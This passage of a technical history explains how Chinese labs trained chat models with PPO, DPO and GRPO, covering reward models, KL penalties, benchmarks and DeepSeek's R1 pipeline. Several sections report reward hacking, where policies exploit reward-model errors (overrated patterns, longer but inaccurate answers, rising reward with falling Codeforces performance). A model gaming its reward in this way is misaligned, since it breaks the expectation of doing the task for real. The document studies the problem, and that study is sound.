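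Accuracy still matters, especially in long training runs. Razin and colleagues found that with an imperfect reward model, the true quality of the answers levelled off sooner and could eventually fall. Liu and colleagues ran PPO with four reward models of about 7B parameters, whose accuracy on a cleaned version of Anthropic's mixed test set ranged from 46% to 78%. On that test set, the more accurate the reward model, the better the policy's answers scored.

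### Style, mathematics and code

Zhipu's reward model seemed to work best for creative writing and worst for mathematics and logic. Hou and colleagues thought this was because people's preferences depend more on style and formatting than on careful reasoning. A hurried annotator may prefer a neat solution with a sign error to a messy correct one. They also found it hard to get the reward model to detect errors in code. Running the code would often reveal these errors, but the reward model scores code without running it.

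The scores also varied greatly between types of task. A high score didn't mean the same thing for a story as for a proof, so Zhipu couldn't treat scores as an absolute measure of quality.

Wen and colleagues later found nearly the opposite pattern, with leading reward models doing relatively well on reasoning prompts. Their test answers came from models ranging in ability from a 1.8B model to GPT-4, so telling right answers from wrong ones may have been easier. Reward models had also improved by then. Zhipu's result is therefore better evidence about the reward models of 2023 and early 2024 than about reward models in general.

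### What had to be built in China

There was little good public preference data in Chinese. *COIG-P* (2025) reports that a 7B chat model based on Qwen2 scored lower on a test of Chinese reasoning and language after training on either of two earlier public datasets. Its score fell from 4.96 to 4.75 with 3,000 comparisons from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and to 3.54 with CValues, a dataset about values.

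English data was surprisingly useful for judging Chinese answers. Wen and colleagues trained reward models on 13 public datasets, starting each from the same 72B Qwen model, and tested them on Chinese answers that people had ranked. On real users' requests, the best English dataset gave 75% accuracy, compared with 68% for the best Chinese one. Anthropic's original English comparisons gave 74%, while a Chinese version gave only 65%. A capable bilingual model can evidently apply much of what it learns about preferences in English to Chinese, though the models of 2023 were weaker and may have been worse at this.

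Comparisons by Chinese annotators worked better still. Wen and colleagues collected about 38,000 human comparisons, which gave 82% accuracy on the same test. About 332,000 comparisons by GPT-4o gave 74%, or 77% after the team corrected for length.

Collecting human comparisons takes a lot of work. The *Cheems* team had 29 full-time annotators, all with bachelor's degrees, and each ranked about 40 sets of three answers a day. Each ranking gives three comparisons, so at that pace the team would need about 64 working days to make as many comparisons as Zhipu did, even without repeating any as a check.

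The annotators also needed guidelines written for a Chinese product. *Cheems* grouped its guidelines under the main headings of harmlessness, truthfulness and helpfulness, much like Anthropic's criteria. But an English dataset wouldn't teach a reward model two of the rules. The harmlessness section required answers to respect "core socialist values", and an answer in the wrong language scored zero.

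The human comparisons have an advantage partly because Wen and colleagues used the same labelling procedure for the test. A reward model trained on those comparisons had therefore learned the standards by which they judged it. But for a company building a product, much of a reward model's purpose is to agree with the company's own standards.

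## Running PPO on Chinese models and what it added

Zhipu, Alibaba and Baichuan trained their policies against these reward models with PPO. They took the algorithm from published papers, but each team had to find settings that kept training stable for its own models.

### Four models at once

PPO keeps four models in memory at once: the policy, the value model, the reward model and the frozen starting model. OpenAI had saved memory by using small reward and value models. The Chinese teams had much smaller policies, so they had enough memory for reward and value models closer to the policy's size. For example, *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on a family of chat models from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes four models of equal size.

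If all four models have 32B parameters, like the larger ChatGLM, the models alone take up roughly 1,150 GB of memory during PPO. Storing a model takes about two bytes per parameter, or 64 GB. Training one usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 512 GB, because the training program also has to track how each parameter has been changing. PPO trains the policy and the value model and only runs the other two. A server with eight of Nvidia's 80 GB A100 chips has 640 GB, so the models would fill most of two servers.

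Zhipu used many more than two servers so that training would finish in a reasonable time. Hou and colleagues report that PPO on a 32B model took at least 8 or 16 eight-chip servers for two to three days, or roughly 3,000 to 9,000 chip-hours. That is a small fraction of what DeepSeek later used for reinforcement learning on R1.

Generating answers took more than 80% of the training time. A model writes one token at a time, and every token requires a pass through the whole network. In pretraining and SFT, Zhipu could assign a few of the network's layers to each group of chips and have each group pass its results to the next. With that setup, most of the chips sit idle during generation, waiting for the next token, so for PPO Zhipu split the calculations within each layer across chips.

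### Warming up the value model

PPO uses a value model's predictions to evaluate each token. This model often starts as a copy of the reward model. Because the reward model was trained only to score finished answers, the value model's first predictions about unfinished ones can be badly wrong.

Suppose the policy's answers receive an average reward of 1.0 but the value model predicts 2.0. Nearly every answer then scores below the prediction, so PPO makes the policy less likely to write good answers as well as bad ones. To prevent this, developers first freeze the policy and train only the value model on the policy's answers. Alibaba and the InternLM2 team did this for 50 steps, and Baichuan did it for 20.

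Zheng and colleagues, the Fudan and ByteDance researchers who released the Chinese and English reward models, found that a warm-up made PPO more stable. They saw little difference between starting the value model from the reward model and starting it from the SFT model. In the InternLM2 team's experiments, though, the value model that started from the reward model made larger errors at first but smaller ones after about 20 steps, and the policy ended up with higher rewards.

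### Keeping the policy from drifting

Zheng and colleagues also showed that PPO can fail without obvious signs. In their first runs, the reward rose and the training loss settled, but evaluations by people and GPT-4 showed no improvement in the answers. The policy had learned to repeat a few patterns that the reward model overrated. Longer answers, more concentrated next-word probabilities, and a large divergence from the starting model were better warning signs.

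They tried many remedies, such as rescaling the rewards and clipping extreme ones, which helped for a while. For longer runs, they found a KL penalty critical, although Anthropic had used a very weak one and seen little effect from it. With the penalty and several other adjustments, they could train for 10,000 steps without a collapse. They called this version PPO-max.

The settings that the Chinese teams published vary a good deal:

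| Model | Value model's warm-up | KL penalty (β) | PPO iterations | Text added to protect other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50 steps | 0.04 | Not stated | Pretraining text |
| Baichuan 2 | 20 steps | 0.2, falling to 0.005 | 350 | None mentioned |
| InternLM2 | 50 steps | 0.01 | About 400 | Pretraining text |
| ChatGLM | Not stated | Not stated | 600 to 800 | Example answers |

In the earlier example, each token of a 50-token answer had become 1.5 times as likely as under the starting model. The penalty for that answer would be 0.81 with Qwen's setting and 0.20 with InternLM2's. With Baichuan's, it would be 4.05 at the start of training and 0.10 at the end. Baichuan presumably wanted to keep the policy close to the SFT model early on, while the value model was still stabilizing, and then let it move further away.

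These numbers don't show which team was strictest, because a penalty's effect depends on the size of the rewards. A team whose reward model gives scores twice as far apart needs twice the β to get the same effect. The InternLM2 team kept its reward model's scores between −5 and 5, and Alibaba adjusted its rewards using a running average.

The InternLM2 team also went back to the 2017 practice of having people watch for exploits. After each of three rounds of PPO, it compared answers from early and late in the round to see which exploits the policy had learned. It then added comparisons to the reward model's training data in which the answer with the exploit was ranked lower. Between 20 and 100 of these were enough to largely fix a given weakness, a small number next to the 2.4 million comparisons the reward model was trained on.

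### Subtracting a reference answer's score

To deal with the way scores varied between kinds of task, Hou and colleagues had the model write one reference answer to each prompt before PPO began. During training, they subtracted the reference answer's score from the new answer's:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here y_ref is the reference answer, and the last term is the usual KL penalty. An invented example, leaving out the penalty, shows the effect:

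| Prompt | Reference answer | New answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a short story | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Prove a theorem | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

The new story has a much higher raw score than the new proof. After the subtraction, the proof gets a higher reward because it improves more on what the model could already do. Subtracting suits the reward model, which was trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt and so never compared a story with a proof.

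The subtraction doesn't change which answer to a prompt scores highest, since it lowers every answer's reward by the same amount. A perfect value model would make the subtraction unnecessary, because it would predict about 3 for the story and −1 for the proof. The subtraction therefore matters most while the value model is still poor. When Zhipu trained the 32B model with and without the subtraction, the reward improved similarly. With it, however, rewards began near zero, and training was steady enough that the team didn't need to rescale them.

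### The model that forgot its name

When asked "who are you?", Zhipu's model identified itself as ChatGLM after SFT, but as an AI assistant after PPO. After PPO, the model also sometimes produced invalid JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. This is a serious fault for a company whose customers feed the model's output into other software, because a single missing bracket can make a JSON file unreadable.

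The reward model probably caused both problems by scoring the right and wrong versions about equally. Most readers would accept "an AI assistant" as a good answer, and a missing bracket is easy to overlook. When the scores are that close, the reward doesn't keep the policy on the right version. The KL penalty resists drift in general, but it doesn't account for one bracket mattering more than a change of wording elsewhere.

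Zhipu's answer was to keep some SFT going during PPO. At each step, the policy trained on its own scored answers and also learned to imitate a small number of human-written ones for the tasks at risk:

objective = average of R(x, y) + γ × average of log π(example answer | prompt)

The formula matches the one OpenAI used to mix pretraining text into PPO, except that it uses example answers instead of web text. Web text can help a model keep its general knowledge of language, but it won't teach the model that its name is ChatGLM. Hou and colleagues list the added training on example answers among their main lessons, though they don't report how much it helped.

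### Qwen and the alignment tax

Alibaba followed OpenAI more closely by mixing in pretraining text. Bai and colleagues found that, with their reward model, the KL penalty alone was enough to protect scores on tests of common sense and reading comprehension, but not on code and mathematics. InstructGPT had needed more than the KL penalty, so how much scores fall evidently depends on the model and the reward model.

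The pretraining text only worked if there was much more of it than PPO data. If its weight was too low, it hardly reduced the tax, and if it was too high, the policy stopped learning from the reward model. The InternLM2 team, however, used only about half as much pretraining text as PPO data, and its model's exam scores barely moved. Zheng and colleagues found that their Chinese model's score on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, fell after PPO, but fell less when they added pretraining text.

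So the tax was real for some Chinese models, but their developers already had a remedy from the InstructGPT paper.

### What people thought of ChatGLM

Zhipu compared its 32B model before and after PPO on 400 Chinese instructions, 50 for each of eight kinds of task. Two annotators judged each pair of answers. Hou and colleagues told them to call ties freely, so that a win would mean a clear advantage.

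| Task | PPO better | Tie | SFT better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 40% | 52% | 8% |
| Role play | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Knowledge | 36% | 50% | 14% |
| Programming | 22% | 72% | 6% |
| Extracting information | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Multilingual tasks | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| Logic | 20% | 64% | 16% |
| Mathematics | 16% | 70% | 14% |
| Overall | 30% | 55% | 15% |

The annotators saw no clear difference on more than half of the prompts. On the rest, the PPO model won about 120 times and lost about 60, which is very unlikely to be luck. That two-thirds win rate is a little lower than InstructGPT's 73% against its own SFT model.

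The gain was largest in creative writing and role play. In mathematics there was almost none, with eight wins and seven losses. The result for programming surprised the researchers because their reward model was poor at spotting errors in code. But many of the programming prompts asked for practical advice, such as how to install software on Linux. Annotators and reward models can judge such advice largely by how clear and complete it looks.

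### What GPT-4 thought of ChatGLM

Zhipu also used a public test, *AlignBench* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2023), which has 683 difficult questions in Chinese, based partly on what users asked an online chat service. GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference answer, which GPT-4 drafted and people corrected. The reference answer counts as an 8.

| Category | Questions | 6B SFT | 6B PPO | 32B SFT | 32B PPO |
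|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 112 | 2.71 | 3.57 | 5.87 | 5.85 |
| Logical reasoning | 92 | 4.02 | 3.90 | 5.42 | 6.02 |
| Professional knowledge | 124 | 4.80 | 5.93 | 7.47 | 7.27 |
| Chinese language and culture | 58 | 5.17 | 5.08 | 6.62 | 6.97 |
| Basic language tasks | 68 | 5.21 | 5.28 | 6.53 | 7.06 |
| Writing | 75 | 6.72 | 7.13 | 7.45 | 7.92 |
| Open-ended questions | 38 | 6.55 | 6.84 | 7.13 | 8.18 |
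| Role play | 116 | 6.34 | 6.16 | 7.38 | 7.96 |
| Overall | 683 | 4.58 | 4.90 | 6.37 | 6.75 |

The 32B model's overall score rose by 0.38. As in the human test, the model improved at writing and role play but not at mathematics, which fits Zhipu's view of where its reward model is strong.

The details fit that view less well. The 32B model's logical reasoning score rose by 0.60, more than its writing score. Logic makes up a quarter of the overall score, so it contributed 0.15 of the 0.38-point gain. Yet people judging answers to Zhipu's own logic prompts had hardly any preference. The 6B model instead made large gains in mathematics and professional knowledge and had a small loss in role play. Some categories contain only a few dozen questions, so the overall scores are more reliable than the category scores.

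AlignBench came from Zhipu and Tsinghua University, and six of the eleven people who wrote the ChatGLM paper had worked on it. Any advantage this gives ChatGLM would matter more in a comparison with its rivals, and should mostly cancel out when we compare two versions of ChatGLM. AlignBench's prompts could still favour PPO if they resemble the prompts Zhipu used in PPO more than those it used in SFT.

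GPT-4's reliability is a bigger concern. Liu and colleagues had people score answers from eight models to 400 of the questions. GPT-4's average scores for the models correlated with the human averages at 0.998, but the models ranged from GPT-4 itself to a 7B Llama derivative, so ranking them was fairly easy. For pairs of individual answers, GPT-4 agreed with people about which was better 75% of the time, excluding ties. Agreement was highest on questions about Chinese language and culture, at 82%, and lowest, at 68%, on open-ended questions, which are also where the 32B model gained most.

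### Were the answers just longer?

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges can favour long answers, and after PPO the 32B model's answers were 24% longer. Hou and colleagues thought this might explain part of the gain in creative writing.

Longer answers can't explain all of the gains, because the 6B model's score rose by 0.32, almost as much as the larger model's, even though its answers became slightly shorter.

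The detailed results of Singhal's length-only experiment, on 7B Llama models in English, give more reason for suspicion. On one set of questions, PPO with an ordinary reward model lengthened the answers from 100 tokens to 230, and AI judges preferred them to the SFT model's 58% of the time. With the length-only reward, the judges still preferred PPO's answers 56% of the time. On a set of conversations, the length-only reward did slightly better than the ordinary reward model, 64% to 63%.

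The judges were responding to more than length. When the SFT model wrote eight answers to each question in the first set and a program picked the longest, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time. The policy trained on length did better, even though its answers were shorter than those. Singhal suggests that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so that the easiest way to write more was to add useful detail. If so, RLHF partly teaches a chat model to explain things more fully, and a team could teach that without knowing much about what people prefer.

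Reward models can also score a detailed but inaccurate answer above an accurate one. One of Zheng and colleagues' Chinese test questions asked who Zou Kai was. One answer correctly described him as an Olympic champion gymnast born in Sichuan in 1988. The reward model gave a significantly higher score to a longer answer that got his birthplace and birth date wrong and listed an Olympic Games in which he hadn't competed.

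### PPO or a bigger model?

PPO raised the 32B model's score by 0.38, about a fifth of the 1.79-point difference between Zhipu's 6B and 32B SFT models, which scored 4.58 and 6.37. After PPO, the 6B model still scored far below the 32B model that had only been through SFT.

This comparison reflects more than size, because the small model was ChatGLM3-6B and the large one was a separate 32B model from October 2023. Zhipu may have changed the training data and much else between them. Still, the comparison suggests that Zhipu had more to gain from a better base model and better SFT than from adding PPO. GLM-4, which Zhipu released in January 2024, scored 7.75, a full point above the 32B model with PPO.

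InternLM2 points the other way:

| AlignBench score | SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| InternLM2 20B | 5.3 | 6.8 |

Here RLHF added 1.2 points to the 7B model and 1.5 to the 20B model, while the 20B SFT model scored only 0.4 points higher than the 7B one. After RLHF, the 7B model was well ahead of the 20B model that had only been through SFT. The two models belong to the same family, so this is a cleaner comparison than ChatGLM's.

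Several things could explain why InternLM2 gained three or four times as much as ChatGLM. Its reward model was trained on more than ten times as many comparisons, and the team repaired it between rounds. The 20B SFT model also started a point lower than Zhipu's 32B one, which left it more room to improve. A different AI judge, CritiqueLLM, did the scoring, but it gave several other models scores within about 0.4 of GPT-4's, so the judge probably isn't the main reason.

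### Better answers or better presentation?

The *InternLM2 Technical Report* also includes tests that don't depend on a judge's taste. These are the results for the 20B model:

| Test | How it is scored | SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignBench: knowledge | AI judge, 1 to 10 | 6.41 | 8.02 |
| AlignBench: mathematics | AI judge, 1 to 10 | 4.28 | 5.38 |
| CompassArena: 520 Chinese questions | AI judge, win rate | 15.2% | 31.4% |
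| MMLU: exam questions in English | Correct choice | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| C-Eval: exam questions in Chinese | Correct choice | 63.7 | 63.0 |
| TriviaQA: general knowledge | Correct answer | 55.5 | 53.9 |
| MATH: competition problems | Correct answer | 31.9 | 32.4 |
| IFEval: precise instructions | Automatic check | 48.7 | 42.2 |

After RLHF, the AI judge rated the model's answers to knowledge and mathematics questions much higher. But the model answered slightly fewer trivia questions correctly than before and solved only marginally more competition problems. RLHF most likely changed how the model presented its existing knowledge, rather than adding to it. The model may have explained its reasoning more fully or organised its answers better, which would help someone trying to learn.

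The model became noticeably worse at IFEval, which contains instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain keyword. This is odd, because InstructGPT's developers had adopted RLHF to make models follow instructions. A reward model that scores the overall quality of an answer may give too little weight to such details, as Zhipu's did with brackets.

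The one clear gain outside the judged tests was on the team's own set of data-analysis tasks, where the model writes code in several steps. The 20B model's score rose from 46.4 to 55.4, so RLHF could sometimes improve practical work as well as conversation.

### Qwen and Baichuan

Bai and colleagues at Alibaba wrote 300 Chinese instructions on knowledge, language, creative writing, code and mathematics. For each one, three human annotators ranked answers from five models: a 7B and a 14B Qwen model with SFT only, the 14B model with RLHF, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers then calculated how often each of the other four models beat GPT-3.5. The RLHF model did significantly better than both SFT models, but not as well as GPT-4.

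The comparison between the two 14B models is a fair test of what RLHF added, and using three annotators per instruction reduces the effect of one person's taste. But Alibaba chose the instructions itself, and 300 is a small number for five subjects. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that measuring the gap to OpenAI's models properly would take a larger and more rigorous test.

Baichuan published the PPO settings for Baichuan 2 but no comparison between its SFT and PPO models, so we can't tell what the model gained from RLHF.

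### Harmlessness and helpfulness

The largest effect of PPO in any of these tests was on safety. Zheng and colleagues compared 7B models before and after PPO-max on prompts they hadn't used in training. For the English model, people judged:

| Kind of prompt | PPO better | Tie | SFT better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 62% | 33% | 5% |
| Requests for help | 44% | 26% | 30% |

Excluding ties, the PPO model won 93% of comparisons on harmful requests and 59% on requests for help. The Chinese model also improved on both.

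The SFT model's weakness on harmful requests may partly explain the difference. The model could recognise some of these requests but still gave harmful answers when a user pressed it. A refusal is also easy to tell apart from a dangerous answer, while two helpful answers may differ only slightly. The researchers didn't test whether more SFT on good refusals would have worked as well.

The team also compared both versions with ChatGPT on harmful requests, using GPT-4 as the judge. PPO cut the English model's losses from 45% to 24% and the Chinese model's from 37% to 29%. The English reward model was trained on Anthropic's public comparisons, and the Chinese one on about 30,000 comparisons that the team paid annotators to make. The team warned that its data was limited and that it had focused on keeping PPO stable rather than on building the best possible model, so a company with more resources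 could probably have done better.

### How much of the quality came from PPO

These results suggest that RLHF made the Chinese chat models of 2023 and early 2024 noticeably better at writing, conversation and handling harmful requests, but added little to their knowledge. On AlignBench, Zhipu's 32B model was already a competitive Chinese assistant before PPO, scoring 6.37 after SFT, compared with 6.08 for GPT-3.5.

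PPO also depended on SFT, but not vice versa. When Zheng and colleagues ran PPO directly on a base model, its command of language deteriorated badly. They concluded that PPO needs a decent dialogue model to start from.

InternLM2 is the main evidence against calling RLHF a finishing touch. If its AlignBench scores are roughly right, users would have preferred a small model with RLHF to one nearly three times as large without it. Better presentation may explain much of this preference, but people choose assistants partly on presentation, and a company competing with ChatGPT would have wanted the improvement whatever its cause.

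As with InstructGPT, these results may overstate PPO's advantage, because the PPO models benefited from tens of thousands to millions of extra comparisons, and no team tried spending the same money on better example answers.

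## How DeepSeek and others replaced parts of the method

PPO was the most awkward part of RLHF to run, partly because it kept four models in memory at once. From 2023, researchers replaced one part of the method after another, and DeepSeek used three of the replacements. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) removed the separate reinforcement learning loop, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) removed the value model, and verifiable rewards replaced human judgement on questions whose answers a program can check.

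### Training on the comparisons directly

DPO came from Stanford University. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a policy on preference comparisons without first fitting a reward model. They kept the goal OpenAI had set for PPO, a high reward minus a KL penalty, and started from the formula for the policy that would achieve it exactly:

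π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

We met this formula in the work of Ziegler and colleagues. The new term, Z(x), makes the probabilities add up to 1. To calculate it, we would have to add up π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over every possible answer to the prompt, which isn't practical. But we can also use the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the ideal policy:

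r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore put this expression into the usual loss for a reward model, with the policy they were training in place of the ideal one:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)])

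Here y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ the rejected one. The loss contains only probabilities that the policy and the frozen starting model can compute.

For example, two answers might have 50 tokens each, with β = 0.1. Before training, the policy and the starting model are identical, so both logarithms are 0, the predicted chance that a person prefers y₁ is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If training then makes each token of the preferred answer 1.1 times as likely and each token of the rejected answer 0.9 times as likely, the logarithms for the whole answers become about 4.77 and −5.27. Multiplying by β gives implied rewards of 0.48 and −0.53, a difference of about 1. The predicted preference rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31, the same values as for the two video clips with totals of 3 and 2.

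Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with larger updates for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

DPO needs much less computing than PPO. By the earlier estimate for 32B models, the policy and its frozen copy need about 576 GB of memory, half of what PPO's four models need. The policy also doesn't have to generate answers during training, because the comparisons already contain them.

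However, the policy learns only from a fixed set of answers and gets no feedback on the new kinds of answer it starts to give. Rafailov and colleagues recommended starting from the SFT model that wrote the answers. If the comparisons came from elsewhere, they first trained a starting model to imitate the preferred answers, to reduce its mismatch with the model that wrote them.

The Stanford team tested DPO on models with up to 6B parameters. DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO did, and it matched or beat existing methods at summaries and single-turn conversations. According to Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, adding DPO to existing training code mostly takes four to six extra lines for the loss.

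DPO didn't catch on immediately. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that when the paper came out in May 2023, many groups were struggling to build open versions of RLHF, and most "aligned" open models had only been through SFT. It took developers until about autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work.

DeepSeek released its first language models, with 7B and 67B parameters, that November, according to Xiong, Wang and colleagues' *DeepSeek* (2025). The company used DPO on the 67B chat model, raising its AlignBench score from 6.43 to 6.69. This 0.26 gain was somewhat smaller than the 0.38 that Zhipu's 32B model got from PPO, and much smaller than InternLM2's gains. The models and data differed too much for these gains to show which algorithm is better. Liu and colleagues had scored Alibaba's 14B chat model at 5.72 and Baichuan's 13B model at 5.25, so DeepSeek's much larger model was well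 ahead of both before DPO.

DPO falls just outside our definition of RLHF because it has no separate reward model for the policy to score well on. But it clearly descends from RLHF, and a company that chose DPO over PPO was still relying on the earlier research. DPO uses the same comparisons, the same model of how people choose and the same penalised objective. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL penalty remains, built into the loss through the starting model.

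### Comparing answers with one another

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about a 7B model for mathematics. PPO's value model is usually about as large as the policy, and it must predict the final reward at every token, which is difficult.

GRPO gets its expectation from other answers. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

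Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy answers a question four times and gets it right on the first and last attempts. The mean reward is 0.5, and so is the standard deviation:

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

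GRPO uses PPO's clipped objective to make every token in answers 1 and 4 more likely and every token in answers 2 and 3 less likely.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare results count for more. If only one of 16 answers is right, its advantage is about +3.9, while each wrong answer gets −0.26. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. Some later methods therefore discard such groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, describes training only on groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. Zhipu had filtered its PPO prompts for much the same reason.

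Comparing each answer with the group's average works like subtracting Zhipu's reference score, except that the standard rises as the policy improves.

GRPO in this form gives every part of an answer the same credit, whether or not it helped, so a pointless detour in a correct solution gets as much credit as the rest. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version in which a reward model scores each step of a solution. A token's advantage is then the sum of the adjusted rewards for the steps that end at or after it.

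GRPO also handles the KL penalty differently. PPO subtracts it from the reward, whereas GRPO puts it directly into the objective and estimates it for each token as:

π₀/π − log(π₀/π) − 1

For a token that has become 1.5 times as likely, GRPO's estimate is 0.07, and for one that has become half as likely, it is 0.31. PPO's version would give 0.41 and −0.69 before multiplying by β. Both estimates have the same average over the policy's own answers, but GRPO's is never negative.

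### What GRPO gained

DeepSeek trained the mathematics model on about 144,000 questions, with 64 answers to each. These are the results without tools such as a Python interpreter:

| Test | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: school word problems in English | 82.9% | 88.2% |
| MATH: competition problems in English | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| MGSM-zh: word problems in Chinese | 73.2% | 79.6% |
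| CMATH: school mathematics in Chinese | 84.6% | 88.8% |

DeepSeek used only questions related to GSM8K and MATH for GRPO, but the improvement carried over to the Chinese tests. PPO had raised InternLM2's MATH score by only half a point. The difference most likely comes from the reward, since DeepSeek rewarded good mathematics rather than answers that people liked.

GRPO itself probably doesn't explain much of the success. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues compared it with PPO on MATH problems, using a model with 2.4B active parameters. PPO did considerably worse when λ, which controls how much the advantages depend on the value model's intermediate predictions, had its usual value of 0.95. When they raised λ to 1, so that the final reward counted in full, PPO came close to GRPO. GRPO's main advantages are therefore that it needs fewer computing resources and is easier to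 set up. In the 32B example, dropping the value model would save 512 GB of memory.

*DeepSeekMath* still used a learned reward model, which DeepSeek trained with a procedure called Math-Shepherd, as *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) explains. GRPO is an algorithm, and whether using it counts as RLHF depends on where the rewards come from, although that review describes it as "an RLHF method".

### R1-Zero: checking the answer

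In January 2025 DeepSeek released two models, R1-Zero and R1, that reason at length before answering. For R1-Zero, the company skipped SFT and applied GRPO directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, inside separate markers.

The reward had two equally weighted parts, neither of which depended on the quality of the model's reasoning. The format reward depended on whether the model had used the required markers, and the accuracy reward on whether its answer was correct. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one. For code, a program ran what the model had written against a set of tests.

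At each step, the policy wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, its average accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for secondary school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers also became much longer, and it increasingly rechecked its work, using words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" five to seven times as often.

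Guo and colleagues left out SFT because they suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit the approaches the model tried. Human solutions often omit the checking and backtracking that turned out to help the model. Earlier researchers had found that PPO on a base model badly damaged its language, but they were rewarding good conversation. R1-Zero's language also suffered, but its mathematical ability did not.

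R1-Zero wasn't completely independent of assistants trained with human feedback. DeepSeek said it hadn't deliberately added synthetic text to the base model's training data, but had found that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model may have learned some reasoning patterns from these answers. That may have made the later rise from 15.6% to 77.9% easier, but it doesn't explain the rise.

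### Why R1-Zero had no reward model

DeepSeek gave two reasons for not using a neural reward model on reasoning tasks. The policy tends to exploit the reward model during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining the reward model to keep up takes more computing power and complicates training.

An experiment with R1's reward model for helpfulness shows the danger of training against a learned reward. As training went on, the reward rose while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. OpenAI had seen the same pattern in 2020 with models trained to write summaries.

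Errors in a reward model matter more in a longer training run. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training, compared with 256,000 for InstructGPT. In Anthropic's experiment with two reward models, the policy seemed to start exploiting errors after about 150,000 samples. A reward model that was good enough for InstructGPT might well have failed long before the end of R1-Zero's training.

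An automatic check is harder to exploit, but it still has to be built. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because it was difficult to determine whether a proof was correct. For some of the programming problems it collected for R1, the original tests weren't public, so it had an earlier model write programs to generate new ones. It kept only the tests that correct solutions passed and that caught incorrect ones. A check of the final answer also can't detect a lucky guess, and about a quarter of the reasoning questions for R1 were multiple-choice science questions, where a guess has a fair chance of being right.

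### Where preferences came back

R1-Zero was good at mathematics but a poor chat assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, and it was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek trained R1 to fix this, in four stages:

1. SFT on thousands of examples of reasoning. R1-Zero wrote the first versions, people made some of them more conversational, and a language model rewrote others in the same style. People then checked the results.
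2. GRPO on reasoning tasks, with automatic checks and a reward for keeping to one language.
3. SFT on about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them for reasoning and the rest for tasks such as writing and translation.
4. GRPO on all kinds of task, with automatic checks for reasoning and reward models for helpfulness and safety.

The language reward was the proportion of words in the right language. In a separate test on a 7B model, it hardly affected the mathematics score but slightly lowered the coding score. DeepSeek accepted this small alignment tax because people prefer reasoning they can read.

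DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the fourth stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. If the batch size was the same as before, those 400 steps would cover about 205,000 answers, including those to reasoning questions. That is slightly fewer than in InstructGPT's whole PPO run. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives another explanation, that preference rewards were feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

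These preferences came from DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek's existing chat model, rather than from human annotators. To build 66,000 comparisons for the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek prompted DeepSeek-V3 four times per pair to choose the better of two answers, putting the answers in random order, and averaged the results. It kept only pairs with a clear difference and made sure that the preferred and rejected answers were of similar length overall. It trained the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe", rather than on comparisons.

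By our definition, even R1's last stage wasn't quite RLHF. It used the same kind of reward model, but the preferences about helpfulness came from another AI model, DeepSeek-V3. People influenced those preferences less directly, through the instructions given to V3, the examples they had edited and whatever V3 had learned from people in its own training.

Testing the model after each stage shows what changed:

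| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024: mathematics | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IFEval: precise instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0: AI judge | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
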